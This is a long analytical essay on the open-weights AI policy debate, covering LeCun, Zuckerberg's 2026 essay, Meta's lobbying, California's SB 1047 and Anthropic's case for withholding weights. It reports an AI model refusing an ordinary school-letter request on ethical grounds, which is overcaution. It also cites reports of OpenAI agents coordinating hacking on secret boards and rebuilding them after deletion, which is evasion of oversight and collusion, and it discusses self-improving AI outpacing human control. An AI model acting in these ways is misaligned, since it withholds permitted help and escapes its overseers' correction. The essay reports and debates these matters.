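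LeCun's attacks became more personal. He had earlier blamed calls for regulation on the "superiority complex" of leading companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. In June 2025 he said that Amodei either had a superiority complex or was "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", as reported in The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. On 22 November 2026, after leaving Meta, he wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating dangers since OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models and "he would stay in control". LeCun offered no evidence in the post that Amodei's fears are insincere. Amodei had said that July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", NDTV (2026) reported. Amodei does want legislation, and described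 what it should contain in a second essay on pacing AI development, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*.

In the same post, LeCun compared Amodei to the Ottoman Empire, which he said had banned printing in Arabic to keep control of religious dogma. NDTV noted that historians have questioned accounts of the ban, and that a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic in 1706. LeCun had given a different reason for the ban in 2024. He said he used to think the rulers wanted to protect dogma, until a minister from the United Arab Emirates told him that the ban protected the powerful guild of calligraphers. The 2024 version is a better analogy for regulatory capture, because in it an established trade uses the law to keep out a cheaper rival. LeCun also acknowledged in 2024 that printing had led to 200 years of religious conflict in Europe, though he thought printing was well worth having. The comparison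 is therefore an argument that AI's benefits will exceed its harms, and it assumes that societies can recover from those harms.

### If he is wrong about language models

LeCun and Zuckerberg supported the same policy despite nearly opposite forecasts about AI. When Zuckerberg made artificial general intelligence a central goal of Meta in January 2024, LeCun told TIME that he hated the term and that language models weren't the way to reach that goal. Zuckerberg's 2026 case for spreading AI widely assumes that superintelligence is near. LeCun told the UN meeting that year that even human-level AI would take much longer than two or three years.

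His view of what language models can do has shifted, however. In 2024 he said that they couldn't invent new things. In 2026 he made an exception for coding and mathematics, where they can "invent new things a little bit" because a computer can check whether a program or a proof is correct. In late November, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof falls within LeCun's exception, but it is more than "a little bit" of invention. A computer can also often check whether an attack on a piece of software has worked, so hacking may well be among the tasks he concedes language models are good at. His rocket-engine argument covers weapons that somebody has to build by hand, but not attacks made entirely of code.

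If language models become much more capable than LeCun expects, his argument about diversity gets stronger, because people will rely more on AI assistants and it will matter more who owns them. His claim that concentrated power is the greatest danger would be harder to defend, since it depends on the other dangers being small. Outside scrutiny would still find faults in a stronger model, but the hope that good AI will defeat bad AI would have to hold for much more dangerous uses.

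LeCun's case against controls on research would lose most of its support. He came close to saying so in 2024, when he told TIME that "future systems are a different story" and would call for weighing risks against benefits. He still favoured opening them up, because he expected the good side to progress faster. Bengio also weighs risks against benefits, but he is more concerned about the risks. According to NDTV, the International AI Safety Report 2026, which he led, weighs the benefits of open weights for research and competition against the loss of control after a release. The report also found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. A government that feared only the newest models could therefore hold those back and still leave the public with a wide choice of assistants. LeCun would object that people won't choose an assistant that is a year behind.

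## Zuckerberg's 2026 essay on the balance of power

On 28 July 2026, Zuckerberg published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) in the Wall Street Journal. He also gave the New York Times an interview that week, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026). The Journal article already contained the main idea of the longer essay that followed, that "balance of power" is "the foundation of safety". According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), Zuckerberg wrote that broad access to AI would deal with threats such as hacking, but he left biological risks to coordination among governments and other institutions.

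Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August. He said he was explaining his values now because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models", according to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026).

### The argument from conflicting values

In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued from the history of software. The essay on Meta's website argues mainly from politics:

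1. People have different values and would make different trade-offs between them.
2. No technology can satisfy opposing values at once. A single superintelligence would have to favour some of them, so it couldn't be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in a democracy.
4. If a few people, companies or governments held superintelligence, or if an AI controlled itself, everyone else would be worse off.
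5. Safety therefore depends on giving superintelligence to everyone, so that the balance of power favours individuals.

The claim about values is true if being benevolent to everyone means giving all people what they want. Zuckerberg's example is a leading model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. People disagree about school tests, but almost everyone agrees that AI shouldn't kill them, and an AI system could disappoint many people while being safe for all of them. Conflicting values are a good reason not to let one company choose everybody's values, but they don't show that spreading AI widely makes anyone safer. The argument for safety therefore depends on the claim that competing interests check one another.

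Democracies rely on courts and police as well as competing interests, and the police are stronger than any one citizen. Zuckerberg accepts this when he discusses crime, writing that the defenders who restrain bad actors must always have more power and resources. He therefore wants a government that is stronger than any criminal but weaker than the public as a whole. That is a reasonable description of a free country, but giving everyone an AI system doesn't automatically produce that balance.

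Zuckerberg also presents the choice as one superintelligence for the world or one for every person. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, also rejects a single centralised system. But in *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026), Brandtzaeg argues that there is a third option, in which people decide together which forms of AI should be public goods and hold the companies to account.

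### When everyone has AI but some have more

Zuckerberg supports his argument with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, they could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure. If only one business had superintelligence, it would beat all the others, but if everyone had it, the economy would be more dynamic.

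PPC Land points out that Zuckerberg never considers access that is broad but unequal. His plan for Meta would create such access. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who wanted more computing power would buy it through a "dynamic auction mechanism". He writes that the auction would direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But a rich person may bid $100 for help with a hobby while a poor person can bid only $10 for help with an eviction. Brandtzaeg objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need. Some people would not even get the free version. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, notes in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* (2026) that a third of the world's people have no internet access.

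Unequal computing power matters most in the courtroom example, because a lawsuit is a contest. If two sides have equally good cases and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, a landlord who puts in nine times as much effort as a tenant wins 90% of the time. That stays true if AI makes both of them a thousand times more effective. In real lawsuits the landlord's advantage is smaller, because a lawyer who has already found every relevant precedent gains little from searching further. A tenant who can't afford any lawyer today would also gain a great deal from an adequate one. So justice could well become fairer, but how much fairer depends on whether extra computing power soon stops helping.

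Zuckerberg's cybersecurity example is stronger, because defenders can share their work. Once a software company fixes a flaw, all its customers can install the fix, including those with no computing power to spare. But attackers can choose their targets. If defenders have 100 times as much computing power as an attacker but spread it evenly over 10,000 separate systems, the attacker can use 100 times as much against any one system as is protecting it. A hospital with old, unusual equipment is in that position, since few others share the cost of protecting it. Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code "verifiably secure", meaning that a computer can check a proof that it has no flaws of a given kind. This would remove much of the attacker's advantage, though he accepts that critical systems need help before then.

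Inequality between businesses could even grow. A startup with little money can currently beat a large company by having better people or ideas. If companies can buy much of that talent as computing power, money becomes more useful, and large companies have more of it. Zuckerberg replies that AI will let people start businesses without raising money or hiring large teams. This would help a new company get started, but it might still be unable to compete with an established company running the same models on far more computers. He says that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" in competition among AI developers. If such small leads matter that much there, large differences in computing power probably also matter when the developers' customers compete with each other.

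### A hosted agent or weights of one's own

Zuckerberg mostly describes giving everyone a personal agent, a program that does tasks for its user. Meta would host it, and people would use it through their devices, including Meta's glasses. He separately promises to "resume releasing some open source models soon". He uses the same argument about power for both, although an agent on Meta's servers gives people much less independence than model weights on their own computers.

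On the day the essay came out, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades, agreed with its goal but objected that a balance of power among a system's users is different from a balance of power over the system. Shimabukuro (2026) quotes him comparing Zuckerberg's plan to "home ownership in a company town". Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, also warned that Meta could make its users more capable while increasing its own power over them.

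A hosted agent is enough to provide most of the everyday benefits the essay describes. A student can learn from a tutor that runs on Meta's computers, and an inventor can use a hosted model to test ideas. Most people would probably get better results this way than from a model small enough to run at home. Programmers can use a hosted model to find flaws in their code, as long as the model's developer allows this.

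Zuckerberg writes that people with superintelligence will check the power of businesses and governments. But an agent that Meta can change, limit or switch off would give little protection to somebody in a dispute with Meta. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick, who supports open and decentralised AI, recalls that Zuckerberg sued people who tried to build services on top of Facebook. A government could also order Meta to cut off a user, but it would struggle to remove a downloaded model from millions of private computers.

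Zuckerberg also promises that an agent will share its user's goals and "not our company's". Users of a hosted agent have to trust Meta to keep this promise, whereas people with the weights can change the model themselves. Austin worries that free agents will depend on advertising, which could let companies pay for an agent to recommend their products.

Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what people tell their agents, and compares it to encryption on WhatsApp. This would be harder to provide, because WhatsApp's servers only have to pass on a message, while a hosted agent has to work on its contents. Meta would need hardware designed to keep its own staff out, and outsiders would need some way to check it. The promise is also far from Meta's current practice. The company can use nearly every conversation with its Meta AI assistant for training, according to Axios,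 although it recently added an incognito mode.

Owning a model's weights doesn't give people the computing power to run it. It also doesn't make their models different from one another, since copies of one model share its faults even after fine-tuning. But if open weights are supposed to let people check powerful companies, their quality matters, because a person with last year's model is poorly placed to check a company using this year's. Zuckerberg's argument therefore supports publishing Meta's strongest models, but he commits the company only to publishing some.

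### Whether mass adoption would prove alignment

Alignment usually means making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend, but Zuckerberg defines it as helping each person achieve their own goals. He argues that people won't trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests. He concludes that developers will have solved alignment by the time billions of people are "using and scrutinizing" AI agents.

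The conclusion follows only if people reliably refuse products that act against their interests. Meta's own history suggests that they don't. Billions of people use its social networks, and Brandtzaeg notes that a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platforms and had enabled the sexual exploitation of young people. Shortly before the essay appeared, a judge there ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards repairing the harm, on top of an earlier penalty of $375 million. People may use a product because it is convenient, because their friends use it, or because they can't see what it does to them.

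Mass use helps reveal some rare faults. If a billion people each give their agents ten tasks a day, a visible fault that occurs once in a billion tasks will appear about ten times a day. But safety researchers worry most about faults that a system hides until it has an opportunity to act. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton points to OpenAI agents that organised their hacking on secret message boards and rebuilt the boards after the company deleted them. The agents acted against OpenAI for months, even though it could examine them far more closely than an ordinary user can examine a personal assistant.

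OpenAI's agents worked together, which is also a problem for Zuckerberg's hope that agents will check one another. He would answer that personal agents will have different owners and goals, and that models from several laboratories with different values could also check each other. Such checking is more plausible among models that different companies train separately than among a billion copies of one Meta model.

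Austin asks what happens when a user wants help with something harmful, such as harassing people or oppressing a community. Zuckerberg writes that there are "important legal and safety boundaries" on what an agent should do. Meta can enforce such boundaries on its own servers, but people can remove them from a model they have downloaded.

### Biological weapons and self-improving AI

Zuckerberg is least confident about biological and chemical weapons. He calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. People have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, he writes, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He wants laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models, and governments to control the physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He would adjust the strategy if harmful examples begin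 to appear.

Controlling materials would help whether models are open or closed. Waiting for harmful examples is a much bigger problem for open models, because the developer can't patch copies people already have. Newton objects that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle harms people can't correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Adam Thierer, who welcomed the essay's optimism in National Review, favours experimenting with AI and dealing with problems as they arise, according to The Week's *Meta*. That approach works when the first accident is small enough to learn from.

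Zuckerberg also discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to make further improvements. He thinks laboratories will have to allow this or fall behind. Such a system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With just under 1% of the world's computers, it could then produce more intelligence than all the others combined.

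To prevent this, he wants Meta and other companies to build so much computing power that they can let AI improve itself while using the "significant majority" of it to pursue people's goals. PPC Land noted that he doesn't define the term. On his own numbers, even 90% might not be enough. The self-improving systems would have the other 10%, and if they became 100 times as efficient, they would have about 11 times as much effective computing power as everyone else. The companies would also have to quickly pass the improvements on to people's agents. Zuckerberg expects companies to copy innovations within months, but a self-improving system could pull further ahead during that time.

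Zuckerberg also mentions the possibility that several laboratories create self-improving systems at about the same time and that these systems check each other. But he doubts that anybody can count on them being benevolent. He asks laboratories to watch their objectives carefully and to coordinate if they see signs of harmful behaviour. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute doubted that anyone could control something so much smarter than people. In this part of the essay, humanity's safety depends mostly on how a few large companies use their computers. Distributing agents or weights to the public doesn't solve the problem, because the public lacks comparable computing power.

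### Sharing unfinished models with the government

Zuckerberg's most specific proposal is for leading laboratories to lend the US government technical staff and give it "intermediate training checkpoints", which are copies of a model's weights saved partway through training. Officials could then use the unfinished model to find and fix flaws in critical systems before the public, including attackers, got the finished one.

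The Trump administration was then implementing an executive order with a voluntary 30-day review of new models. Zuckerberg had objected that 30 days was a significant time in such a fast-moving field, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. He writes in the essay that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Sharing checkpoints would let the government do some of the review during training, so it might get the benefits with little or no delay.

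But an unfinished model may lack abilities that the final one has, because developers often add skills late in training and a model can do much more once it has the right tools. Officials could patch every flaw they find with a checkpoint and still face new ones when the finished model comes out, so early access can't fully replace a final test. Zuckerberg accepts that taking longer may be safer when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead. He prefers close collaboration to a fixed timetable, but he doesn't say who would decide whether to delay a release if the government and the company disagreed.

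The proposal also fits poorly with the idea of equal access. The US government would get models before anyone else, and Zuckerberg suggests that it might need "some period of advantage" in using them. Goertzel pointed out that the essay's "everyone" is subject to such exceptions and to export controls. If Meta then published the weights worldwide, hospitals and power companies in other countries would face the new model without the same preparation. The US government could share its fixes with them, but the essay contains no plan for that.

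### Changes since the 2024 letter

| Subject | 2024 letter | 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| What people would get | Llama's weights | Mainly a hosted agent, plus the weights of some models |
| Main historical comparison | Linux | Democracy and markets |
| How AI stays safe | Outsiders find faults, and large institutions restrain small attackers | Outsiders still find faults, but people's agents also check one another |
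| What defenders have | More computing power and similar models | More computing power, early access and sometimes better models |
| Standard for misuse | Whether a model helps more than a search engine | No specific standard |
| Value of being ahead | Any one model gives its owner little advantage | Even two months is "incredibly valuable" |
| China | It will steal closed models anyway | The US should release models quickly and keep its export controls on chips |

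Zuckerberg kept the claims that open source software is more secure and that defenders can rely on greater computing power. He dropped the detailed comparison with Linux, the claim that Llama was cheaper to run, and the argument that China would steal closed models. The essay doesn't mention Llama by name. The focus on "personal superintelligence" came from his July 2025 letter. The new essay adds a long discussion of jobs, the proposal to share checkpoints, and a defence of distillation.

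Mowshowitz objected to the 2024 letter that defenders wouldn't have better tools than attackers if everyone had the same models. Giving defenders better models answers this objection, and Zuckerberg now accepts that they will sometimes have more advanced ones. But that requires somebody to keep those models from the public for a while, and he also writes that restricting access leads towards centralisation.

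Zuckerberg's new view of technical leads implies that Meta gives up more by publishing its models. In 2024 he could say that Meta lost little by publishing Llama, because competitors would soon have something as good. If a two-month lead is incredibly valuable, publishing the best model at once gives that lead away, including to Chinese laboratories. This would be a reason to publish older or smaller models and keep the newest ones closed.

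Zuckerberg also no longer proposes comparing a model with a search engine, a standard that outsiders could at least try to test. Meta's board will approve the safety criteria for releases, but the essay doesn't list those criteria or explain which models Meta would publish.

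## What Meta asked governments to do

Meta made a more cautious case to officials than Zuckerberg made to the public. In March 2024, four months before his letter about Linux, the company told the US government that some models should stay closed and that nobody can take back weights once they are public. It still opposed nearly every binding rule on releasing weights.

### The comment to the Commerce Department

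An executive order had told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to report to President Biden on powerful models with public weights. NTIA asked for comments, and Meta (2024) sent in almost 50 pages. Its main request was that the government keep restrictions on open models to a minimum. It also asked for:

- a focus on how responsibly companies develop all AI models, whether or not they publish the weights
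- more money for the US AI Safety Institute, which was working on ways to test models, and faster cooperation with similar institutes abroad
- federal legislation based on common standards, so that companies wouldn't face different rules in each state
- a foreign and trade policy that promoted open AI
- protection from foreign governments that discriminate against American companies or demand access to their models.

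Meta wanted officials to judge open models by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with older technology and closed models. Its example was phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing harmful software. Criminals sent these long before language models existed, and the harm comes only when somebody acts on the email. Meta therefore recommended better login systems instead of limits on models, and noted that language models are good at spotting such emails.

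Phishing is a favourable example, because a better-written email doesn't give a criminal a new kind of attack. Marginal risk can also be misleading over a series of releases. Existing technology includes open models already released, so a new model adds little marginal risk if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last. But twenty releases that each raise the risk by 1% together raise it by 22%.

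Meta also argued that secrecy doesn't protect anyone for long, because closed models leak and open models catch up with them. Zuckerberg later used the point about leaks in his argument about China. Meta wrote that there was "no empirical evidence or reason to believe otherwise" about open models catching up, and cited Llama 2, which beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests. But GPT-3 was three years older, and a three-year delay could be very valuable to a government that needed time to prepare for a dangerous model. Meta could have supported its point about leaks with the first Llama, which leaked as a torrent on 4chan, but it left that out. It described the first Llama as a model it had given to researchers and improved with their feedback before offering a commercial licence.

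When NTIA asked which risks of open weights were the most severe, Meta answered that it would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept investing in them. It compared this to 5G, where it said unclear American rules had discouraged US companies from helping to set technical standards and so helped Huawei dominate the market. This may be a good reason not to restrict open models, but it has no bearing on the harm that published weights could do.

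### What Meta conceded

Elsewhere in the comment, Meta acknowledged the main disadvantage of open weights. It wrote that faults can be harder to fix because the developer can't issue patches. It also said that a determined and well-funded actor could get around any method it knew of for regaining control of published weights. It said this was why it concentrated on assessing models before release.

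Meta also wrote that "not necessarily every model should be open sourced". A developer might give a very advanced model to researchers first, or keep a model closed because it had cost too much to train to be given away. Meta had already limited access to Audiobox, an audio model, partly because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. It had also withheld a model that reconstructs images from brain activity.

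Meta urged NTIA to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, on standard descriptions of the threats and on thresholds for test results. These would guide Meta on "how and whether we decide to release certain models", so they could have led it to withhold some. But Meta called compulsory tests premature while experts still disagreed about how to measure the risks, so following the standards would have been voluntary.

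Meta also rejected computing power as a measure of danger. The executive order used a cutoff of 10²⁶ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Meta argued that a small, fine-tuned model could become just as risky with far less computation.

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1. It recommended against restricting weights "for currently available systems", in the words of NTIA's summary (NTIA 2024). NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* says officials should collect evidence, evaluate it, and keep the option of restricting "certain classes of model weights" later. This gave Meta what it most wanted for the time being. But Meta had also argued that the government shouldn't focus on whether a developer publishes its weights, and NTIA still treated publication as something the government might one day need to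 control.

### California's SB 1047

California legislators were considering duties that courts could enforce. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train.

No Llama model reached the cutoff. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a third of the cutoff. Meta was therefore worried about its future models. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a group that Meta had founded with IBM, complained that the bill would "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

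The bill changed several times. An official analysis from June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), lists these main duties for a developer:

- Before training, write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down.
- Before release, assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", and take reasonable steps to prevent the model and altered versions of it from doing so.
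- Don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of such harm.
- Report safety incidents to a new state agency within 72 hours of learning about them.

Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

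Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a letter that June. He wrote that the bill required developers "to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the safety tests it called for. He also said it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and would make it harder for small businesses to compete. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta had never before publicly opposed a state's attempt to regulate AI.

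The complaint about benchmarks was fair, but a month later Meta relied on its own tests when it released Llama 3.1. A company can learn something useful from a test before the field agrees on it, but it is harder for a court to decide whether the company tested enough.

### Duties that depend on control

Sherman's strongest objection was that the bill imposed "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who could be responsible for what other people did with their technology, as GovTech reported. Developers can't monitor or recall weights they have published, so they may be unable to meet a duty that would be routine for a company that hosts its model.

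| Duty | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harmful use | Filter requests and close accounts | Train the model to refuse, which users can undo |
| Fix a dangerous fault | Change the model for every user | Publish a new version, which people can ignore |
| Shut the model down | Switch off access | Switch off only the developer's own copies |
| Report incidents | Look for misuse in its records | Wait to hear about misuse from somebody else |
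| Assess risk before release | Test the model and its filters | Also test what people could turn the model into |

By June the bill required a developer to shut down only the copies of a model it controlled, so the duty didn't cover copies on other people's computers, which an open developer can't reach. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The reporting duty was also fairly light for open developers, because the 72 hours began only when they learned of an incident.

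The duty to prevent harm from altered copies was much more demanding. The bill made the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy unless someone had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune it. That is almost as much computation as Meta used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model from scratch.

The committee supported the bill but doubted that developers could guarantee safety after extensive fine-tuning. The bill's limit for altered copies was 30% of its cutoff for new models. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures cited by the committee, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 30% of which would be 3.9 trillion. OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The 3.9 trillion tokens would be about 20 million times as much. No developer could test every change that people might make within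 that limit. The committee proposed letting the new state agency revise the limits from 2027.

Under an amended version from August, the bill's other requirements didn't apply to anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. This removed a burden from small companies, but it didn't help the original developer predict what those companies would do.

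### Whether losing control excuses the developer

Supporters of the bill replied that a developer chooses to give up control. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which sponsored the bill, said that a company imposing such a severe risk on the public without good reason "should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences". Meta knows before a release that it won't be able to monitor or recall the model. On this view, it should consider that when deciding whether to publish, and should withhold the weights if it can't make a dangerous model reasonably safe in other people's hands.

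Calvin's reply is persuasive for the harms the bill covered. Whoever uses a model to attack a power grid is more to blame than the model's developer, but that person may never be caught and couldn't pay for the damage. The developer can prevent the harm by withholding the model, but can't do so after publishing it. If the law excused developers because they had lost control of their models, a company could reduce its legal responsibility by choosing the riskier form of release.

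Liability can also deter releases that would do more good than harm, particularly when the developer gives its model away. Suppose that publishing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits to the public and $50 million to Meta, with an expected $100 million in harm. The benefits would far exceed the harm, but if Meta had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that critics of SB 1047 feared companies like Meta would close their models to reduce their liability, which would hurt the startups that use them.

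SB 1047 reduced this problem by covering only very severe harms and asking for reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. Wiener insisted that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing". But the word "reasonable" offers limited reassurance when nobody has agreed what counts as a good test, and a company's lawyers might advise it to keep a model closed to be safe. Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and Hugging Face, none of which shared Meta's financial stake, wrote to Wiener that they supported the bill's aims but wanted significant changes to protect open source developers (Mozilla, 2024).

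Safe Secure AI, a website supporting the bill, answered in *Setting the Record Straight* that leading laboratories had already promised the White House to reduce risks before release. Meta had cited those voluntary commitments approvingly in its comment to NTIA and wanted federal legislation to draw on them. The main difference under SB 1047 was that the state could have sued Meta for failing to do such work properly. In The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another sponsor, said that "liability is alien to tech".

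Before the legislature passed the bill, eight Democratic members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, and he did in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Meta had made that point to NTIA, but Newsom did not give Meta's main objection to the bill, about developers who can't control their models, as his reason. A year later California passed another AI safety bill by Wiener, SB 53.

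Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill was vetoed, and Chinese developers still came to dominate the open-weight market, though this might have happened sooner if the bill had become law.

### Europe and the Trump administration

Meta's comment to NTIA praised American officials for studying the issues first and accused the European Union of trying to "regulate first and understand later". In a joint statement in August 2024, Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of Spotify, argued that fragmented and inconsistent rules would keep Europe from benefiting from open source AI. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's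 AI Act. Meta remained subject to the act.

The Trump administration was more sympathetic to Meta's view. Its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, told the government to encourage open-weight models and left the decision to release them with developers. It said America needed leading open models "founded on American values". Meta had warned NTIA in 2024 that foreign models might not reflect those values.

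### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Meta and 24 other organisations published an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Four days earlier, reports had said that the US administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware (*Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The letter doesn't mention China, but a ban on Chinese models could have become a precedent for restricting American ones. Simon Willison thought the letter's purpose was clearly to discourage the government from banning or limiting open weights on safety grounds (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

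Press accounts differ on who signed because the list kept growing. The original version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed. The list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but still not Anthropic.

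The signatories asked policymakers to:

- give startups and researchers more access to computing power
- invest in shared training data, tools and tests
- avoid "premature restrictions" on open models
- deal with unlawful copying of closed models through narrow rules that don't restrict distillation in general.

Meta's 2024 comment did not include the request about distillation. Meta had an obvious interest in this request because it made Muse Glimmer by distilling its own larger models. A narrow rule against copying other companies' models wouldn't affect that kind of work, but a broad restriction on distillation might.

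The letter concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are difficult to trace or reverse. It also recommends protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile because nobody can recall a published model after it has demonstrably caused harm.

When Meta signed the letter, it hadn't yet published the weights of any Muse model; Muse Glimmer came out 17 days later. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but that same month Meta had started selling access to Muse Spark 1.1, whose weights it had not published. Meta was therefore defending other companies' releases and its own freedom to release weights later, and the letter didn't commit it to publishing anything.

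### What Meta told officials and what it told the public

Meta told both NTIA and the public that outsiders find faults in open models, that closed models leak, and that American restrictions would help foreign competitors. The July 2026 letter repeats the argument about outside scrutiny, adds that defenders need open models, and warns that restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

In its legal arguments to NTIA, Meta compared restrictions on open models to old export controls on encryption, which the government had later relaxed, and noted that officials had sometimes treated software as speech protected by the First Amendment. It also wanted policy to focus on how people use AI and to divide responsibility among the original developer, the companies that adapt a model and the people who use it. This approach would favour a company that publishes weights, since most of what happens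 to its models happens after release.

Zuckerberg's 2024 letter went further than Meta's comment to NTIA by relying on large institutions to stop smaller attackers. On misuse, Meta's comment relied on testing before release, outside scrutiny and marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already pose. Those arguments allow for withholding a model that fails its tests, whereas Zuckerberg's set no condition for withholding one.

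The 2026 documents also differ on what defenders need. The industry letter says they need models with "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. Zuckerberg's essay, published less than three weeks later, argues for giving some defenders a head start.

Meta told NTIA in March 2024 that it decided on each release case by case, and that a developer might keep a model closed for business reasons as well as for safety. Zuckerberg's July 2025 warning that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources was consistent with this, though it sounded like a change of policy to people who knew only his 2024 letter.

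## The case for withholding the most capable weights

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the open-weights letter of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July, in which he also denied ever seeking a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but objected to publishing untested models that might do serious harm, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards.

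Most people who argue for withholding weights accept open release below some level of capability. Meta has also said since 2024 that some models should stay closed. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the limit lies, who sets it, and how sure a developer has to be before publishing.

### Why a mistake is permanent

Amodei made the argument to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, the month Meta released Llama 2. According to Hendrix's transcript of the hearing, he said that a company controls a model it hosts, but a published one is "entirely out of your hands".

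Amodei told senators that testers would probably pass a dangerous model as safe at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, because they were still learning how to measure the risks. He therefore wanted a way to recall models after release, in addition to tests beforehand. If a model is hosted, its developer can correct the testers' mistake when somebody notices it, but if the weights have been published, the danger lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy.

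Tests before a release also can't cover everything people will do with the model later. In his July 2024 post *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio warned that fine-tuning could bring out dangerous capabilities in a published model. He accepted that people can also trick closed models into misbehaving, but thought attackers would find weaknesses more easily in an open one.

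Amodei conceded that developers might find ways to make safeguards harder to remove from published weights, and he wanted Congress to challenge advocates of open models to do so. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, lists 16 technical challenges. Progress on them would weaken the case for withholding weights, but developers still couldn't recall a model after releasing it.

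### Where the critics draw the line

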